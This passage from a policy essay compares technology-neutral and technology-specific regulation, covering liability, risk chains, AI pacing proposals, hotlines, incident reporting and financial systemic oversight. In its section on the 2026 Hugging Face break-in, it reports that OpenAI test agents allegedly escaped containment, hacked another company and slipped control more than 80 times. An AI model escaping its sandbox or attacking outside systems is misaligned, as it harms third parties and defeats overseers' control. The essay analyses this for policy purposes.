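| Technology-neutral | No noise above 50 decibels between 10 pm and 7 am | No activity that might hurt others |

The choice also affects who has power. A specific rule leaves most decisions with the legislature or agency that wrote it, while a neutral one gives more discretion to the police, prosecutors, judges and companies that have to interpret it, sometimes with odd results. Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act to protect free speech online, but Airbnb has invoked it against restrictions on short-term rentals. A broad rule that fits badly can also delay a better one, because legislators may believe they have already dealt with the problem.

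### Leaving the work to the courts

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson trusts general law more than Bennett Moses or Crootof and Ard do. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he accepts that new technology sometimes requires legal changes, but wants them to be rare, modest and general. Courts would make most of them, one case at a time.

His most detailed example is the elevator. Nineteenth-century judges treated elevator accidents much like any others and asked whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed statutes. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. New York barred women from operating one before seven in the morning, and some women complained that the real aim was to give the jobs to men. Minnesota required operators to have a licence only in cities of more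 than 50,000 people.

The history is less one-sided than Dickinson suggests. Other statutes of the period required safety clutches and automatic doors, which are hard to object to. Dickinson himself worries less about unwise safety standards than about companies shaping the rules to suit themselves, and about the rules then locking in old designs because agencies can change them only slowly. Mississippi's law on age checks for social media shows how rules can end up favoring larger companies even by accident. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply.

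Dickinson thinks existing law can handle much of what AI does. A company can be liable for a false and damaging statement that nobody meant to write, as when a telephone directory misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, an AI developer would be liable if a defective design made its chatbot defame someone, or if the developer learned of the falsehood and failed to correct it.

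Accidents are harder, because a victim may be unable to show what went wrong inside the software. Courts could impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, or presume carelessness when that kind of accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness. Dickinson cites the lawsuits over Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves. In 2013 a federal judge let the litigation proceed although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a specific software fault with certainty. Reports of the same problem led Ryan Calo to propose a robotics commission with the expertise to find the cause. A court can decide who should pay without finding the cause, which helps injured people but leaves engineers not knowing what to repair.

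Dickinson has good reason to distrust legislatures, but legislative restraint also favours one side. Crootof and Ard point out that if the law permits a technology until someone proves harm, the people it harms have to organise and press for change. If the law forbids it until someone proves safety, that burden falls on the companies that expect to profit, which are usually fewer, richer and better organised than the public. Some of the law Dickinson relies on came from a legislature. Congress passed the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1914, and its ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices removes the need to prove an intent to defraud. The act is good evidence for broad statutes but weaker evidence for leaving matters to judges.

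### Regulating uses and the chain that leads to harm

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, also want rules based on conduct and harm, but they expect governments to regulate actively. They begin by distinguishing task-specific from general-purpose AI. A task-specific system does one job, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Its makers know the job and can check its predictions against what past borrowers did. Systems for hiring and housing raise similar worries about discrimination and unexplained decisions, so one set of rules can reasonably cover them all.

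The developer of a general-purpose model trains it to find patterns in vast amounts of text or images, and other people then adapt it for different jobs. One model might write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. The dangers are unsuitable content in the stories, invented facts in the legal documents and security flaws in the code, which have almost nothing in common.

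A rule on the model itself, like those in the EU AI Act for general-purpose AI, has to apply across all these uses, so it can refer only to features they share. Most of those are technical, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Regulators can measure these features easily but can infer little from them about how people will use the model. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A threshold for computing power could cover a harmless climate model and miss a program that spreads misinformation but took little computing power to train.

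They think tests of a model before release have the same weakness. Evaluators cannot list every task in advance, so they test general abilities such as reasoning. The results may not predict how the model will perform in a particular law firm, after the firm has adapted it and lawyers have found their own ways of using it. This argument is convincing for everyday harms, but less so where the ability itself is the danger. Whoever ends up using a model, a regulator needs to know how well it can break into computers, and a test can measure that.

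Their account also raises a difficulty for Dickinson. Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and do not blame telephone makers for crimes that people plan by telephone. The developer of a general-purpose model may be unable to foresee most of its uses. If another company has since retrained the model, a court may struggle to separate the two companies' contributions to the harm, and a victim would have to pay for the long investigation.

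Wang and colleagues propose that regulators study the "risk chain", every step between an intention and the harm. For a biological weapon, someone has to form an idea, obtain genetic data, turn the data into a living organism, then grow, test and release it. Regulators would first ask what makes each step difficult, such as a lack of knowledge, money or materials. They would then work out which existing rules depend on that difficulty, and whether AI reduces it.

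If AI makes the reading and planning easier but the person still needs a laboratory and controlled materials, screening DNA orders and licensing researchers may remain effective. Officials might then do better to strengthen those controls than to write a new rule on models. If AI revealed a route that avoided controlled materials, those controls would be much less effective. The method is general, but applying it requires specialists in each field. The barriers in biology overlap with the control points that supporters of separate regimes rely on, and copyright or credit would need a different analysis by different people.

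### Crops that fall outside the rule

A rule tied to a technique gives people a reason to change the technique. The legal scholar Dan Burk uses the term "perverse innovation" for inventions that obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with European rules on genetically modified crops.

Recombinant DNA technology lets scientists combine or insert chosen pieces of DNA in a laboratory. The European Union regulated crops made this way because the public feared for its health. Breeders can also expose seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random genetic changes, and then select plants with a useful trait. Either method might produce a crop that survives a weedkiller, but only the first requires a long and uncertain approval. According to Wang and colleagues, seed producers moved to the second method, although its crops may be just as risky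 for food safety and the environment, or more so.

Bennett Moses observes that most new technologies, unlike tax loopholes, are not attempts to escape a rule. Crops bred with radiation are a mixed case. Breeders were using radiation decades before anyone invented recombinant DNA, so they did not devise the technique to avoid the European law. But the law gave them a reason to keep using radiation and to prefer it to a more precise method.

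Defenders of specific rules reply that a legislature can update them. Crootof and Ard describe ways to plan for updates, such as an expiry date that forces legislators to reconsider. The American copyright statute that forbids people to break digital locks provides for a review every three years, which has produced exemptions for fourteen classes of work. The European crop rules changed more slowly. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that they covered newer gene-editing methods, while older methods with a long safety record, such as radiation, stayed exempt. A precise edit therefore faced stricter rules than random damage from radiation. The European Commission proposed lighter rules for some edited plants in 2023, 22 years after the EU adopted the main directive.

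A legislature can also tie the rule to a trait. Canada assesses plants with novel traits whether the breeder used genetic engineering, radiation or ordinary crossing, so breeders cannot avoid the assessment by changing their method. But officials must decide which traits count as novel, and some conventional breeders must go through the assessment too. A comparable rule for AI would cover any model that could, for example, break into well-protected computers, however little computing power its developer used. It would still be a rule about models, so it would depend on the kind of testing that Wang and colleagues distrust.

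### Harms too large to await a lawsuit

A lawsuit normally follows an injury, but the threat of being sued is supposed to make companies careful beforehand. That threat is weaker when the possible damage is more than the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is running a project with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $1 billion. A precaution that costs $3 billion and removes the danger would be worth it for society but not for the company. Insurance, which Dickinson recommends for unexpected losses from AI, has a similar limit, because no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

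Wang and colleagues accept this objection in part. They would allow rules based on technical features as a last resort, under three conditions:

- a technology-neutral rule would be impractical;
- the harm is severe and plausible, and comes from the technology itself;
- the benefits of the rule outweigh the damage it might do.

Supporters of general law see nuclear safety as the clearest exception, because radioactive contamination is too severe and lasting for governments to act only after it happens. They think general-purpose AI may also be an exception where it could help someone make a biological weapon or where people could lose control of it. These exceptions bring their position on the largest dangers close to the case for governing each technology separately. The two sides differ mainly over how often a government should make an exception.

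General law can also prevent some harm. A judge can issue an injunction, which orders someone to stop or change what they are doing, before anybody is hurt. But the person who asks for it has to know about the danger in time and be able to prove it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

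California sued OpenAI on 16 November. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint relies on two old, general kinds of law. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) says it was deliberately worded broadly enough to cover new kinds of misconduct. Public nuisance law covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The attorney general's office made much the same point as Easterbrook when it said that OpenAI's technology may be new, but the state's laws against harming the public and cheating consumers are not, according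 to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating AI companies under its power over unfair or deceptive practices. It had taken early steps in the investigation before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It also planned to seek testimony from top executives at both companies.

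California filed its suit exactly four months after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which is quick for a government. A White House meeting with AI executives in the same period led only to a voluntary pledge on safety systems. But a lawsuit only begins the legal process, and reports of the case describe no ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law.

General law has already uncovered some information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public when California sued. These figures come from the complaint and do not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. The state also says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem is still unknown.

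The potential fines are small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000. The state could argue for a much higher count, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices. The injunction it seeks may matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the injunction would make OpenAI monitor its systems and secure its testing environments. To write such an order, a judge would have to decide what counts as a secure environment for AI agents, and Dickinson hopes to avoid technical rules of that kind.

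Existing law also fits the event imperfectly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has argued that nobody would ask what to do about a tool that did what someone told it to do. But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face in July. Anti-hacking laws generally punish people who break in knowingly or on purpose, so they are an awkward basis for a case against the developer. California instead has to show that OpenAI tested its models carelessly or misled the public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the allegation that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. If the state can prove that, ordinary ideas of carelessness fit the case well.

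OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may help its defence, but it also supports a rule that binds every laboratory. An injunction would bind only OpenAI, and its rivals would gain if safer testing took longer. Other plaintiffs want courts to make a larger decision than most regulators ever do. Days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups asked for a halt to further AI development by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

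General law was in force throughout but did not prevent the break-in. California's attorney general had advised companies well before 2026 that existing state law applied to AI. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT, on grounds including negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). An injunction against unsafe testing might have helped, but to seek one, a prosecutor would have needed to know about weaknesses in a private company's tests. Scrutiny after the break-in did not end the problem either. California alleges that another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened.

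California's technology-specific law did not prevent the break-in either. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risks of using their own models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB-53*). But developers write the frameworks themselves and do not need permission to run a dangerous test. An inspector with the power to stop such a test might have prevented the break-in, if the inspector had spotted a weakness that OpenAI's own staff had missed.

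The break-in is also hard to cover with rules about uses, because no customer was using the models and OpenAI had not released at least one of them. Wang and colleagues' approach could cover the case only if testing counted as a use. A legislature could, for example, require anyone who tests the hacking ability of software agents to contain them, monitor them and stop them automatically if they escape. Rwanda's rules for civilian drones, which Crootof and Ard describe, are a possible model because they set a level of safety and let companies choose how to reach it. Such a rule would apply however a developer had built the agents, but officials would need specialists to judge whether the containment was good enough.

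## Whether shared causes can be acted on directly

Someone who accepts that racing, secrecy and weak coordination make many technologies more dangerous may still prefer separate regulators, because a government may be able to act on those causes only through a chip, a laboratory or some other part of a particular technology. For example, a legislature can require a company to screen DNA orders before shipping them, but it can't forbid two companies to be rivals. Most of the dispute is about whether governments can act on these causes directly. If they can't, a body for shared causes would end up doing the technology regulators' work with less knowledge of each technology.

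### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers helps to show what each side has to believe. Suppose that three known technologies carry yearly catastrophe risks of 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1%, and that technologies nobody has thought of yet carry another 0.3%. The total is 1%. A regulator that removed three quarters of the largest risk would save 0.3 percentage points. A programme aimed at a driver common to all the technologies would have to cut every risk by 30% to save as much:

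break-even cut = saving from the technology programme ÷ total risk that the driver programme reaches

If unknown technologies carry 0.8% instead, the total is 1.5% and the break-even cut falls to 20%.

The driver programme might also fail. If it has a one-in-four chance of working, then even if success would remove all the risk, its expected reduction in the first case is at most 0.25 points, which is less than the regulator's.

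| Risk from unknown technologies | Total risk | Cut needed if the driver programme is sure to work | Cut needed if it has a one-in-four chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.0% | 30% | No cut is enough |
| 0.8% | 1.5% | 20% | 80% |

The example assumes that the risks can be added together, that both programmes cost the same, that the regulator is certain to succeed, and that the driver programme reduces every risk by the same proportion. Adding the risks introduces little error when they are this small. Unequal costs would matter, but a government could at least estimate them.

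The result depends on the last two assumptions. Regulators can fail too. If this one had an even chance of success, its expected saving would be 0.15 points, and a driver programme with a one-in-four chance would need a cut of 60% in the first case and 40% in the second. The reach of the driver programme matters even more. If it affected only the three known technologies, a programme sure to work would need a cut of about 43%. If the government could reach the driver only through the most dangerous technology, the programme would need a cut of 75%, the same cut the technology regulator was already making.

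The answer also depends on the risk from unknown technologies, which nobody can measure. Assuming this risk is 0.8% instead of 0.3% lowers the break-even cut by a third, even with no new evidence.

### The 2026 proposals to slow the AI race

Racing is the shared driver that people in the AI industry have most openly asked governments to restrain. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Willison says intense competitive pressure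 is part of what concerns the signatories.

The signatories wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They turned to a government because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains, many developers thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

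In September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom worsens the risks of AI and that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

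Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord has no legal force, and none of the four measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

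On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes his five rules in detail. Only one of them would transfer easily to another field.

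| Proposed rule | What it attaches to | Use outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments for training, internal use and release | A model | Possible, but each field would need its own questions |
| Testing by public agencies or licensed outsiders | A model | Possible, but with different tests |
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | A company | Fairly direct, since a biology laboratory could host them too |
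| A wait of 60–90 days before a more capable model helps improve later ones | AI research that uses AI | No obvious counterpart |
| Power to block a model when its abilities outrun its safeguards | A model's abilities | Each field would need its own measure of ability |

Amodei also wants to stop shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. His reasoning matches the racing model, in which a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. But chip controls work because AI needs scarce chips, so they would do nothing about a race in synthetic biology.

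The proposals therefore target a shared driver with instruments that apply to only one technology. In the invented example, if AI were the technology with a 0.4% risk, a pacing law that cut its danger by 30% would lower the risk by 0.12 percentage points rather than 0.3. The reduction would be larger if AI speeds up dangerous work in other fields, as Amodei fears it could for biological weapons. If AI accounted for half of the 0.3% risk from unknown technologies, for example, the same law would lower the risk by 0.165 points. That is a good reason to give AI priority, but it depends on AI's unusual influence on other fields.

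Other AI leaders called for limits that week, but they asked for different things. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was no way forward without regulation.

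Congress had passed no law on the subject by 2 December. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article that relies on Reuters for this point, reports that Democrats plan a wave of AI bills when they take control in January. Senators from both parties were already negotiating a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge such blocks in federal court. These bills also cover only AI.

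### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who helps lead President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. In the article that Ya Libnan reprinted, he argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can afford but a company with many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of a $10 billion budget and 10% of a $50 million one.

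In October, Sacks had objected to a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he expected the threshold eventually to catch much smaller companies. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's failed SB 1047, so on the same assumptions about chips, 3,000 chips could reach it in a little over three months. As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will be able to afford that much. A threshold based on a company's spending would exempt them, but it would also exempt small developers whose models might be dangerous.

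His suspicion has precedents. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for forty years and never approved a new major carrier. The column also criticises Amodei's September essay for not mentioning product liability. Amodei answered this criticism in November by proposing that companies remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. The fixed costs remain a problem. But a rule can favour large companies and also reduce danger, so evidence of capture would be a reason to redesign the rule and would not show that the race is harmless.

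Sacks's own remedy is simpler. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. Anthropic has partly tried this. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will test a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

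Yet ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Sacks could cite this as proof that Amodei does not mean what he says, and Amodei could cite it as proof that one company cannot slow down alone, so the figure does little to help choose between the two explanations.

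Other critics consider the plan too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the five rules but doubts that they would be effective, since a company could write a risk report that met the law's wording and revealed little. He also thinks that laboratories have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Embedded evaluators in other industries could face the same problem.

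### Laws that already act on competition

Competition law is one instrument governments have that affects racing in every industry. It generally pushes companies to race harder, because it forbids rivals to agree among themselves to hold back. Amodei acknowledges that some agreements to slow down would be legally difficult without government support, and Sacks calls the same idea a cartel.

A 1984 act of Congress reduced the risk under competition law for companies that do research together on any technology, and later amendments extended it to joint production and to bodies that set technical standards. A similar act could protect safety agreements, such as one among DNA suppliers to screen every order or one among AI developers on tests. This is probably the clearest way for a government to act on racing without naming a technology.

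Safety agreements between companies would also be easy to abuse. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls. The companies, which had presented the agreement as cooperation in the public interest, settled. An official who reviews a safety agreement needs enough knowledge of the industry to tell whether the companies are delaying something dangerous or merely expensive.

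Product liability also covers every industry, and Sacks prefers it to an approval process. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe's new strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. They apply to products in general, including software. Liability makes cutting corners more expensive for every competitor at once, as an answer to racing should, but it is weakest for the largest disasters.

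Export controls show how quickly governments can apply an existing power to a new technology. American export law covers goods from machine tools to missile parts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, which said it had about 90 minutes' notice, could not check its users' citizenship and had to block everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that the models stayed offline for several weeks. Officials could use the existing law, but they applied it without a practical way to block only foreign nationals.

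### Hotlines between rivals

Measures for sharing information may work across technologies more easily than measures that limit what people build. Washington and Moscow set up their first direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. The link was meant for nuclear emergencies, but the two governments first made major use of it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, to explain their naval movements to each other.

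The United States and Russia have a second communications link, between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers they opened in 1988 to exchange notices about missiles. In 2013 they agreed to use it for cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. The link delivered the warning but could not make Russia change its policy, and emails that Russian intelligence had stolen continued to appear online until shortly before the vote.

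In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces. They kept the AI channel separate, copying an old method rather than extending an existing institution. Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) notes that the White House document did not specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would require it. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had earlier mentioned uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by private groups as subjects of discussion. To use the channel for either, officials would need to recognise the incident and know enough to describe it.

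A hotline also works only if someone answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though a direct telephone link had connected the two ministries since 2008.

A hotline also does not reduce the rivalry itself. At the September summit, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and cited its lead over China as a reason not to share technology. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government included the agreement in a written statement, which makes it hard for either to hold the other to it.

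### Reports of accidents and wrongdoing

Incident reporting has spread across industries more than hotlines have. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns.

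American railways later adopted a version of aviation's system for reporting mistakes, and NASA runs both. The largest freight railways promised to join after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, but only some did, partly because companies and unions disagreed about when a worker who reports a mistake should escape discipline. England's health service has collected millions of reports from hospitals since 2003, but with much less visible benefit than in aviation. Collecting reports was easier to copy than acting on them, which required people with the time and knowledge to investigate and enough authority to change how colleagues worked.

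AI developers face the same problem of trust. According to California's complaint over the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. Amodei's embedded evaluators would report incidents, so the public would rely less on companies to admit them. The evaluators would still need to understand AI well enough to recognise an incident.

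Baum gives whistleblower protection as one reason for an integrated regime, but it has already been applied across technologies without one. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army. The act lets a private person sue a company that defrauds the government and keep part of the money recovered. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle a case brought under the act over security flaws in its video surveillance software. The law needed no amendment to cover software, but the man who brought the case had first reported the flaws to Cisco in 2008, and an eleven-year delay would be too long to help in a fast-moving emergency.

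Whistleblowing works faster when a specialist can check the claim. In 2015 Erika Cheung, a former employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. Its inspectors visited the company's laboratory that autumn and within about four months found problems that put patients in immediate danger. A biologist who reported a secret pathogen project, or an engineer who reported a model that deceives its testers, would need inspectors with very different training.

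There is thus better evidence for acting directly on secrecy and misunderstanding than on racing. Hotlines, accident reports and whistleblowers bring information to people who can use it, but they don't make winning a race less valuable.

### Whether the race moves elsewhere

Supporters of governing shared causes also argue against separate regimes on the grounds that rivals seeking an advantage may respond to a limit on one technology by turning to another. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and the naval powers responded by competing in large cruisers, whose numbers it had left unlimited. They had to negotiate limits on those in 1930. The Soviet–American agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile. The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's heavy artillery but did not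 mention rockets, which the German army began to develop around 1930.

In the invented example, suppose money and talent move from the most dangerous technology to the second and raise its risk by half, from 0.2% to 0.3%. The regulator's net saving falls from 0.3 percentage points to 0.2, and the break-even cut for the driver programme falls from 30% to 20%. To cancel the benefit, displacement would have to double the risk from both of the other known technologies. Partial displacement weakens the case for a separate regime but seldom makes it pointless. The naval treaty, for example, stopped a costly race in battleships for more than a decade.

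When states limit one technology, their race is more likely to shift to another if it serves the same purpose. In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that arms races, overuse of common resources and AI development are all coordination failures with the same structure. He also argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, partly because nothing can substitute for it. By contrast, the United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones in 1969. If Dasdan is right, states will resist limits on AI more strongly than they resisted limits on biological weapons, but if they did accept a limit, they would have fewer other technologies to race for.

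Although his account emphasizes a common structure, it is still useful to technology regulators because the obstacles he lists, such as the difficulty of verifying restraint and the ease of entering the field, vary from one technology to another. His main recent evidence is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. The war shows how fast competition can overwhelm restraint when countries are fighting for survival, but it is weaker evidence about companies in peacetime, because a government can inspect and fine them.

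Displacement can also be useful. When Anthropic postponed training its next model, it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are due to join them, according to InfoCom. A regulator could encourage such moves by making permission to continue depend on progress in safety, as Amodei's fifth rule would. But the regulator would first have to decide what counts as progress in safety for the technology in question.

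## What regulators with a systemic mandate have achieved

Since the 2008 financial crisis, financial regulators have tried to monitor the whole financial system as well as the firms in it. No other regulators have monitored a whole system for so long on such a scale. Their job resembles the one that supporters of governing shared causes have in mind, because a financial crisis can start in a bank, an insurer or a pension fund. The European Union's more recent law on AI also uses the phrase "systemic risk", but with a different meaning.

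### What bank supervisors missed before 2008

Before 2008, most supervisors checked whether each bank had enough capital to survive its own losses. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, who lose their money before depositors do. A supervisor could approve every bank and still miss the danger that they would all react to bad news in the same way.

Suppose ten banks own all the bonds of a certain kind. Each holds £100 billion of them, funded by £5 billion of capital and £95 billion of borrowed money, and each wants to hold bonds worth no more than 20 times its capital. If the price falls by 1%, each bank loses £1 billion. Its remaining £4 billion of capital supports only £80 billion of bonds, so it has to sell £19 billion.

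Suppose also that selling a tenth of all the bonds lowers their price by 1%. If only one bank sells, the price falls by about 0.2%, and the bank loses roughly £0.15 billion on the bonds it keeps. If all ten banks sell, the price falls by about 1.9%, and each loses another £1.5 billion, which is more than the original loss and forces it to sell again. Each bank's decision to sell is prudent, and a supervisor looking at one bank alone would have approved it.

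Much the same happened in 2007 and 2008 with securities built from American mortgages. Markets for borrowing could also close to everyone at once. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, met its capital requirements and raised its dividend in July 2007, but it got most of its money from investors, who stopped buying mortgage debt that August. By mid-September its customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. Britain's Financial Services Authority later admitted that it had supervised the bank badly. Better supervision of that one bank would have helped, but nobody could have told from the bank's own accounts that the whole market was about to close.

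Risk also built up outside the banks. A unit of the insurer AIG had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities, and the federal agency that supervised AIG specialised in savings banks. The American government eventually committed about $180 billion to rescuing AIG, largely because its failure would have passed those losses back to the banks.

### America's Financial Stability Oversight Council

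Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve and the other main financial regulators, as well as an independent insurance expert. Its three purposes are to identify risks to financial stability, to end the expectation that the government will rescue large firms, and to respond to emerging threats (Federal Register, 2026).

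Most of the council's powers are advisory. It collects information, helps regulators coordinate and recommends stricter standards, which the regulators can decline to adopt. Its strongest power is designation, which places a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision and requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. The Federal Reserve then sets rules for the company's capital, liquidity and risk management.

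The council has designated four companies in this way, and none of the designations is still in force. The dates below come mainly from Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) and Regulation Tomorrow's *The last SIFI falls* (2018).

| Company | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council lifted it after the company had shrunk |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | 2016 | The council lifted it after the company had sold much of its business |
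| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council found no significant risk that the company could threaten stability |
| MetLife | December 2014 | January 2018 | A court had overturned it in 2016, and the government's appeal ended |

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can reduce risk. Its parent, General Electric, sold more than $200 billion of lending assets before asking the council to lift the label, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Lifts Systemic Risk Tag on Slimmed-Down AIG* (2017). In a U.S. Treasury statement, Secretary Jacob Lew called this proof that designation was "a two-way process". But designation was only part of the reason for the sales. General Electric also had reasons of its own to leave finance, since its lending arm had needed government guarantees in the crisis.

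### The MetLife case

In July 2013, the council told MetLife, a large life insurer, that it was under consideration for designation. Over the next 17 months, MetLife sent the council more than 21,000 pages of material and met with its staff 12 times. The council then voted nine to one to designate the company, with the member appointed for his knowledge of insurance voting against.

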